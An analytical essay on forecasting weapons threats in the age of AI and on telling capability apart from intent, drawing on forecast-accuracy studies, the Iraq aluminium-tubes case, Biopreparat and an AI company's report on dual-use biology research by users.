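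For a rare event such as a biological attack, an analyst can estimate each stage separately. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses six estimates, from the number of groups with the resources and intent to the number of people who might die. It draws on past cases, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews. A reader who disagrees with the total can see which estimate to dispute. But errors compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If each of the six were double its true value, the total would be 64 times too high.

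The most testable method is to make predictions that events could prove false. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* offered nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has gone wrong and ask why. The four researchers look for mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to an attack, which makes the paper useful even if no attack happens. However, nobody can score a prediction about how an attack will occur until one does, unless the prediction has a deadline.

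Analysts can use the Brier score to grade predictions that include probabilities. It is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The score means little until it covers many separate events. Nine predictions about one attack aren't independent, because a single surprise about the attackers could make several of them wrong.

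### How accurate old forecasts were

The most relevant test of military forecasts gave an encouraging result. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts made between 1991 and 2000, nearly all of them about 2020. The forecasts came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, a U.S. Army project and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments in all, with at least four scientists judging each forecast.

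The judges counted a forecast as entirely true if the technology had reached level 8, was on sale or was in operational use, even experimentally, in any country, and they could give partial credit to other forecasts. The average score was 0.76, and 81% of the forecasts were at least half true. By the loosest measure, 89% had pointed to a field that had advanced and was still attracting research money. Kott was the chief scientist of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, so this measure partly rewards forecasters for agreeing with institutions like the laboratory.

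Forecasts about information technologies (sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command) were the most accurate, averaging 0.87, while those about physical technologies (weapons, protection and vehicles) averaged 0.65. Favaro and colleagues mistakenly cite this result as showing that physical technologies were easier to forecast.

Part of the gap comes from the list itself, which included conflicting forecasts. It had one forecast that lasers would not be available on ground or air platforms and another that a combat aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft. A similar pair was about electromagnetic guns. At most one forecast in each pair could be entirely right, which lowered the average for physical weapons however predictable they were. But Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found the same pattern in 100 forecasts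 from 1967 about the year 2000. Fewer than half were good and timely overall, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct.

The method of Kott and Perconti could miss a great deal.

- They didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. A writer who made ten correct forecasts but overlooked the small drones now common in Ukraine would have scored 100%.
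- They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air technologies, and anything too sensitive to judge from public sources. The result therefore says nothing direct about WMD.
- They dropped vague forecasts and removed caveats from others, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available".
- They published their results in 2018, before the target year.

They also ignored how early a technology arrived, as long as it met the deadline. An earlier study they cite was stricter, and counted a forecast as successful only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted interval. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, that means between about 2013 and 2027, so a technology that arrived in 2005 would count as a success only in the later study. By the stricter rule, about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer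 ones.

New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger test that a contractor ran for the Pentagon in 2012. The team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Related published research found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and numerical methods were best at predicting when. An office could therefore ask experts which capabilities to follow, then use cost or performance data to estimate when they will arrive.

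Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, told NATO that such forecasts are 76% accurate or better and can guide research spending. The evidence supports that use, where being a few years early does little harm. Buying weapons, however, requires knowing how they will perform in war. Connable (2026), in *Betting on blue*, considers the evidence behind NATO's forecasting inadequate for this purpose, at least for land warfare.

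### Hype and false alarms

Forecasters can correctly predict that a weapon will exist but misjudge how much it will matter. Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, compared what analysts had expected of four Russian weapons with how they performed in Ukraine, and found the expectations wrong for all four. Patriot air-defence missiles intercepted two supposedly revolutionary hypersonic missiles, the Kinzhal and the Tsirkon, according to Texas National Security Review's *Beyond the Hype* (2026). The Oreshnik ballistic missile caused alarm that soon faded. Analysts had paid little attention to kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided glide bombs, but these proved effective.

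These four weapons show that people can exaggerate one weapon and underrate another at the same time, but four examples from one country in one war can't establish how often analysts are wrong. Tracy advises analysts to ask first how a new weapon would perform in the kind of war armies fight now. This is good advice for most weapons, although Tracy acknowledges exceptions such as nuclear weapons.

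Hype persists partly because a dramatic warning can attract readers or a budget, and few people check it years later. Tracy lists past warnings of revolutions in biological weapons, cyber warfare and the 3D printing of nuclear weapons that have not come true. An office can discourage hype by recording every forecast with its author and date, scoring it, and publishing the scores inside the organisation.

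A false alarm isn't always a mistake, however. Suppose that preparing for an attack costs $1 billion and prevents $20 billion of damage if the attack comes. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 5%. If a government prepared for many threats that each had a 6% chance, no attack would come about 94 times in 100, but it would still have been right to prepare each time. Ministers are more likely to accept this if analysts give them the 6% at the start. If analysts say only that an attack "could happen", each false alarm will look like an error.

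### Updating too slowly

Analysts who have seen many false alarms may keep an estimate after the facts have changed. Early in the First World War, British commanders underestimated how much machine guns strengthened defenders in trenches, and the armies on the Western Front needed several years to develop tactics that made attacks possible again.

AI makes this error more likely. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that humans could solve all the environments and that the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the perfect score, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

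The test has nothing to do with weapons, so the result isn't evidence that a weapon is nearer. But an analyst's claim that models could not do such tasks, which was correct in March, would have been badly wrong eight months later.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, found a similar problem in biology. It surveyed experts about the risk of a human-caused epidemic and concluded that they were underestimating what language models could already do. Ignorance of biology probably doesn't explain this, since most of the experts had doctorates. They may have been judging models they had used some time before.

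### How often to look again

NATO published its previous trends report in March 2023, two years before the current edition, and Australia also publishes its outlook every two years. If a team needs six months to write such a report, the evidence is six months old on publication and 30 months old when the next edition replaces it, or 18 months old on average. That is acceptable for metal alloys or shipyard construction, but less so for AI models, because the whole rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 could happen three times within 30 months.

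An office can review each part of an estimate on a different schedule. For the drones in the first example, it might check every three months what models and onboard software can do, so that two or three checks fall within an eight-month rise. It could review factories, training and military doctrine once a year, since these change more slowly. Repeated surveys can help track expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth round of a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. If some questions stay the same from round to round, analysts can see how quickly each group is changing its mind.

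Shorter intervals between reviews still leave gaps, so an office also needs triggers, events that force an early review. The Forecasting Research Institute has shown how to choose them. In its survey, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, but raised it to 1.5% if models achieved certain test results. Readers therefore knew in advance which results would raise the estimate fivefold, and the higher figure applied if a model had already achieved them.

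An office that follows AI and weapons might choose triggers like these.

| Event | Estimate to review |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches the best restricted model on a drone-guidance test | How many groups could produce guidance software |
| In a laboratory trial, a third of novices with AI complete tasks that about one in twenty completed before | How far inexperience holds small groups back |
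| Engineers find target-recognition software in several wrecks of the same drone | How much that drone can do without an operator |
| A government orders thousands of a weapon that it had only tested | When ordinary units will have it |

A trigger should specify the test conditions. For example, "a model scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3" would have forced a review with the adapted set-up but not with the standard one. The trigger should also name who must act and set a deadline, perhaps two weeks. Once a model gets a perfect score, the test can no longer detect improvement, and the office needs a harder one.

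A trigger requires analysts to review their estimate, but not to raise it. They may find that a higher test score makes no difference because the group they are watching still can't obtain explosives. Too many triggers would leave them no time for other work. If an office has ten triggers and each has a 20% chance of going off in a given year, it should expect about two early reviews a year and keep enough staff free to do them.

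## Why capability does not reveal intent

Regular reviews can keep an estimate of capability up to date without showing what anyone intends to do. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter in the 2005 report of a presidential commission on American intelligence, describes an estimate from October 1997. American analysts judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a nuclear bomb, but they could not say whether it had started in the six years since the Gulf War. Iraq might have been months from having the material, or it might not have been working on it at all.

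To get from "they can" to "they mean to", an analyst has to establish five things:

1. A government or group has a particular tool, material or skill.
2. It could help to make a weapon.
3. The people who have it want it for that purpose.
4. Their leaders have decided to build the weapon.
5. The leaders would use it, or threaten to use it, against somebody.

Papers, purchase records and satellite pictures can show what someone has and could do with it, but they reveal much less about purposes, decisions and plans. A country might enrich uranium so that it could build a bomb quickly, yet never decide to build one. Another might build a bomb to deter an attack, with no plan to use it first.

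### Capability can create intent

Participants in the National Defense University workshop pointed out that the capability to make a weapon can come before the intent and create it. A leader who would reject a fifteen-year weapons project might approve an eighteen-month one, so a civilian programme that completes most of the work in advance can change the decision. American officials worried about this early in the nuclear age. In a 1957 report cited in Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the CIA wrote that a country with a fairly large civilian nuclear programme would need "only relatively little investment" to start making weapons.

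AI could shorten the sequence further. A group that uses a language model to write propaganda already has a tool that can answer questions about weapons, and a member may ask one without any plan. If analysts find no intent this year, that is therefore only weak evidence that there will be none next year.

The workshop participants also cautioned that a government's own research and warnings send signals. They cited a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

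The memo alone can't explain al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons. Harmouch (2026) writes that the group had long wanted to acquire them, and that its leaders saw this as an obligation years before the attacks of September 2001. Bin Laden called it a "Muslim religious duty". The warnings may have suggested a means to people who already wanted to kill on a large scale. Al-Zawahiri may also have exaggerated the warnings' influence to persuade a colleague that the group had neglected the subject.

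Defensive research can mislead a rival. When a defence laboratory makes a small amount of poison to test gas masks, foreign analysts may learn about the poison but not the masks. When an AI company publishes a test of how well its models write drone guidance software, armed groups can also read the results. Defenders still need to know about the danger, so officials and companies have to decide how much detail to include in their warnings.

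### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. They later obtained samples from a seized shipment. The CIA thought Iraq most likely wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, to enrich uranium for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, disagreed. Its analysts wrote that the tubes could serve as centrifuge rotors but were poorly suited to this, and that Iraq more likely wanted them for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The IAEA's experts agreed with the department. But the U.S. Army's specialists in conventional weapons thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident in its view.

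All the agencies accepted that the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge. According to *Case Study*, this agreement led many analysts at the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency to treat the tubes as evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. In a joint assessment issued in October 2002, most of the agencies called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" and judged that Iraq would probably have a bomb within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Department of Energy rejected the argument about the tubes but accepted that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, based on other evidence.

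After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group investigated and found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. The table compares most of the agencies' interpretation of each main sign with the innocent explanation for it.

| Sign | How most agencies read it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very precise specifications | Rockets don't need such precision | Engineers hoped to make the rockets more accurate, and some wanted to impress their superiors |
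| Size and alloy | They exceeded what rockets need | Iraq had declared rockets with tubes of the same size and material in 1996 |
| Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets | A cover story, in the CIA's view | The claim was probably true |
| Attempts to buy magnets | Parts for a centrifuge plant | Sources had linked the magnets to Iraq's missile programme |

Even if the tubes were for rockets, the investigators had reason to wonder why Iraq kept trying to import better ones. It had built rockets with less precise tubes before, and it accepted some lower-quality ones just before the war. The investigators attributed these attempts largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of a demanding boss, which an outsider would have had trouble guessing in 2002. Still, the Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that the information available before the war indicated the tubes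 were for rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

The CIA's treatment of Iraq's denial shows how a suspicion can become impossible to disprove. Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether or not this was true, so the denial had a diagnostic value of about 1 and analysts should have ignored it. The CIA instead called it a cover story and counted it as support for the centrifuge theory. The 1996 declaration deserved much more weight, because Iraq had made it years before anyone argued about these tubes. Analysts can guard against this mistake by writing down in advance what they would expect to see if the innocent explanation were correct.

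An earlier mistake in the opposite direction helped to cause the one in 2002. In November 1990, the agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s, because they had not detected an organised nuclear weapons programme there. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected. By 2002, they worried about being surprised again, and the CIA attributed its lack of information partly to Iraq's skill at hiding things. The workshop participants noted that a lack of evidence may mean secret work or no work.

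The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. It considered their original suspicion reasonable, given Iraq's history, but criticised them for letting it become a presumption. They were partly right about intent, since the Iraq Survey Group found signs that Saddam Hussein was still interested in nuclear weapons and might have restarted the programme once sanctions ended, though his ability to do so was declining. But even a leader's real wish for a bomb doesn't show that anyone is working on one.

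### Biopreparat

Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation, hid a biological weapons programme behind civilian science. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted into an inner circle. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic cites Biopreparat as a precedent for researchers who may not know what their work is for.

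A visitor to a research institute could talk to honest scientists about genuine research and wrongly conclude that the institute is not developing weapons. Suppose the institute employs 5,000 people and 200 of them know that it is. If the visitor interviews 20 employees chosen at random, there is a 44% chance that none of them knows, and any who do have good reason to lie. The visitor would learn more by asking who chooses the research questions, who receives the results and which parts of the institute are closed to most of the staff.

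The best evidence of intent may come from an insider, but insiders can be wrong or dishonest. Nearly all the American intelligence about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because his stories matched what they already believed. High rank doesn't make an insider reliable, so analysts need details that somebody else can check, such as a building or a delivery, or a colleague who independently tells the same story.

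If analysts had insisted on direct evidence of a weapons purpose, they would have avoided the mistake about the tubes but might have cleared Biopreparat. If they treated every suspicious use of dual-use technology as weapons work, they would catch another Biopreparat but also accuse many vaccine institutes. No level of suspicion can prevent both errors, but better evidence about purpose can reduce both.

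### Five biological cases

Anthropic's report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could in principle support biological weapons. It does not name the institutions or countries.

| Research | Legitimate use | What raised concern |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a virus in ways that could make it more harmful | Vaccines and treatments | The application suggested civilian research, but the work was to take place at a military institute |
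| How an animal virus adapts to mammals | Early recognition of dangerous natural strains | The research could produce a virus with greater pandemic potential, and the user had concealed their identity |
| How some viruses disable immune defences | Making weakened viruses | The same knowledge could help to strengthen a virus |
| A catalogue of venom components, with software to improve them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Some of the components could lead to paralysing agents |
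| Redesigning toxins | Mostly medical | The user asked Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports |

Anthropic banned the accounts but wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The bans are not evidence of intent either. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic says it banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. Those rules would apply equally to a cancer researcher in the same city.

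People also conceal things for reasons other than weapons development. Anyone in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to hide their location to use it, whatever they are studying. The vague progress reports deserve more attention, because being vague doesn't help anyone get access to an AI model. But a scientist might be vague to protect a discovery from rivals or to follow a national secrecy rule.

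The amount of help a user gets from AI reveals little about the user's purpose. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, which would be equally useful to an honest or a dishonest scientist. In the second case, Anthropic judged that Claude had provided mainly clerical help with planning and data, partly because Anthropic's safeguards had limited the user to weaker models.

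Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the company did not know whether the research in the first case was meant to be weaponised, though he found it worrying that a military institution was doing it. Outside readers of the report went further. Volz reports that Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former head of the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns about "bad actors".

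Klein's description fits the published evidence best. Weber told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons. That would be a good reason to investigate a military institute in one of those countries, but it doesn't show what a particular project there is for. Weber and Monarez have relevant expertise, yet neither gave Volz any further evidence of what the scientists intended.

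Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. An analyst should expect this when weapons work is rare, even among users selected for their institutional ties. The count does not show how many of the 35 were weapons work, because Anthropic could not determine the scientists' intentions any better than in the other five cases.

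### How leaders and agencies judge intentions

Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares three theories of how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. In the first, they look at changes in its military strength. In the second, they look for actions that a state with hostile plans would be less willing to take, such as withdrawing troops or joining a binding treaty. Under this theory, a friendly speech is weak evidence because a hostile state can easily give one too. The third, which Yarhi-Milo proposed, is that leaders and intelligence agencies notice different evidence because of their beliefs, their jobs and what they know best.

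She tested the theories on British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and on American views of the Soviet Union under President Jimmy Carter and during President Ronald Reagan's second term. Her own theory best fitted the evidence, which included more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Intelligence agencies inferred intentions mainly from weapons and forces, which they had spent years learning to count. Leaders relied more on personal impressions and on what they already believed.

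In April 1938, Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. They assumed that Germany would wait until it was ready, but it invaded Poland in September 1939. Hitler's private assurances also misled Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain and other British leaders. Personal meetings aren't always misleading, though. Reagan became convinced that Soviet intentions had changed partly because of his impressions of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

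American agencies sometimes reasoned in a circle. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions. Analysts who follow AI could easily do the same. Suppose they assume that a rival wants AI mainly for its army and therefore count all its new data centres as military capacity. If they then cite the growth in that capacity as proof of hostile intent, they have only repeated their assumption. Analysts can catch this error more easily if they record which estimates depend on an assumption about intent.

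Actions that required sacrifices from the Soviet Union didn't settle the arguments about its intentions either, because some American officials interpreted them to fit what they already believed. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still thought the Soviet Union wanted to expand even after Gorbachev had made major concessions. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, didn't see the invasion of Afghanistan as proof of a general Soviet plan to expand.

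Yarhi-Milo did not assess whether the observers judged intentions correctly, so her study can't show which method is more accurate. She also studied only democracies judging dictatorships, because other governments' records were not good enough. But her findings suggest that leaders and agencies should tell each other what their judgements are based on. A minister who has met a foreign leader and an analyst who has counted that leader's missiles may use the same word, "intent", for conclusions drawn from different evidence.

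### Should governments plan for capability or intent?

Many defence planners prefer to prepare for what a rival can do rather than what it intends, because intentions can change faster than defences can be built. A leader can change their mind in a day, and a new leader may have different aims, while a vaccine or an air-defence system may take years to produce. The political scientist John Mearsheimer goes further, arguing that states have to assume the worst about each other because no authority above them can protect them. AI adds to the case for caution because people can repurpose general software much faster than they can convert a factory.

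Others reply that planning for the worst can bring it about, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. If one country arms because its neighbour might attack, the neighbour may see the new weapons as a sign of hostility and arm too, even if neither wants a war.

This could reverse the result of the earlier invented example, in which spending $1 billion to prevent $20 billion of damage was worthwhile at a 6% chance of attack. Suppose the preparations cut the damage from $30 billion to $10 billion but also frighten the rival. If they raise the chance of attack from 6% to more than 8%, the government would have done better not to prepare.

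Worst-case planning can also draw attention away from real threats. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that untested scenarios displaced expertise on unconventional weapons after the attacks of September 2001. After the 2003 war uncovered no such weapons in Iraq, American policymakers turned away from the subject, although Russia, Syria, North Korea and Iran continued to develop and use them. The article blames the scenarios partly on people from other fields. That explanation is incomplete, because the government's own specialists made the mistaken assessment of Iraq.

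Yarhi-Milo found that leaders did not always assume the worst, so a new weapon does not necessarily start an arms race. However, a rival's intelligence agency is likely to treat the weapon as evidence of hostile intent and tell its leaders so.

How much evidence of intent a government needs should depend on how it plans to respond. Stockpiling vaccines or improving disease surveillance threatens nobody and is useful in a natural epidemic, so evidence of capability is usually enough to justify it. A public accusation, sanctions or a military attack could do great harm if the suspicion is wrong, so these need good evidence of intent. New missiles fall in between, because they may deter a hostile rival or alarm a peaceful one.

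An AI company faces a milder version of the same choice. Anthropic argues that the most capable biology models should be available only through programmes that check who users are. These checks can reduce the danger without anyone having to work out what a scientist intends. They would also shut out some honest researchers, especially those in countries the company distrusts.

### When outsiders can tell what a technology is for

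Governments might escape the security dilemma by agreeing to limit a weapon and checking that everyone complies. Vaynman and Volpe examined when this has worked for 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They argue that two features matter. One is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses. The other is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology, because inspecting something used everywhere may also reveal other military or commercial secrets.

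| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Aircraft and warships: agreements with limited inspections or none | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: no agreements |

In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans demanded inspections to tell the two apart, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known sites. American analysts could now distinguish them, so the United States stopped demanding inspections and reached agreements to limit missiles.

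Vaynman and Volpe use four criteria to judge whether outsiders can identify a technology's purpose: its physical appearance, how it is developed, where and how it is deployed, and how quickly it can be converted from civilian to military use. By these criteria, AI's purpose is very hard to identify. An army and a delivery company could use the same route-planning model, trained in the same way, and could switch its purpose within minutes. Analysts have the best chance of telling the two uses apart by looking at deployment, including who controls the model, what equipment it is connected to and which unit acts on its output.

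Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI face insurmountable challenges. Their cases offer some support for this. Of the five technologies that were both widespread and hard to distinguish, only biotechnology produced an agreement, and that treaty has no system for checking compliance. But AI is not among their 24 technologies, and five cases are too few to rule out an agreement on one narrow use of AI.

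### Evidence that does bear on intent

Analysts can learn something about intent from choices that make sense mainly for a weapon, especially expensive or risky ones, though each choice could still have an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Why it bears on intent | Innocent explanation | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military control | Officers choose the questions and receive the results | Armies pay for medicine, protective equipment and basic science | Whether the results go to doctors or to a weapons unit |
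| Concealment beyond commercial need | Someone accepts costs to hide the work from people who would normally know about it | Fear of theft, sanctions or protesters; a routine secrecy rule | Who can't see the work, and whether the secrecy outlasts the patent application |
| Weaponisation tests | They answer questions about delivery and harm | Tests of masks, detectors or defences | Whether anyone uses the results to improve a defence |
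| Doctrine and training | A force is preparing to use the weapon | Planning for an enemy's weapon; bluff | Whether units practise attacks as well as protection |

Military control is the easiest of these to discover but often the least conclusive. An army's medical and weapons services may use the same letterhead, so analysts have to trace the work to a particular unit and find out what that unit normally does. A change to military control can reveal more than military control from the start, because someone had to decide that the army should take over, but the reason may be mundane, such as a university running out of money.

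Analysts can assess concealment by comparing a project with similar ones. A company developing a medicine may keep its molecules secret for years, but its investors, insurers and safety inspectors still know roughly what it is making. If the people running a project hide its purpose even from their own safety inspectors, protecting a patent is a poor explanation. But a country that fears air strikes might also hide a legal factory, so analysts have to consider what the people involved are afraid of.

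Weaponisation tests usually provide the strongest evidence because they most directly show what the finished product is meant to do. But if an office waits for one before it investigates, the remaining work may take only months, and it may be too late to prevent the weapon. The office can use weaker signs to decide where to look and still wait for stronger evidence before it accuses anyone. Some tests are also ambiguous, such as when a defence laboratory releases a harmless powder to learn how an attack would spread through a railway station, since an attacker would want the same measurements.

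Written doctrine is useful evidence of intent because a force needs instructions before it can use a weapon reliably. A published document may be meant mainly to frighten a rival, so training, supplies and orders to particular units deserve more weight. The absence of such signs is informative only if outsiders would expect to see them. Conventional units train in large numbers and often outdoors, while a few officers could prepare for a biological attack in one building.

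Analysts should report capability and intent in separate sentences, each with its own level of confidence, and state what evidence would change their judgement on intent. For the military institute, they could fairly write that its scientists could probably do the research, that nobody outside the institute has established the purpose of the research, and that tests of ways to spread the virus would be a reason to suspect a weapon.
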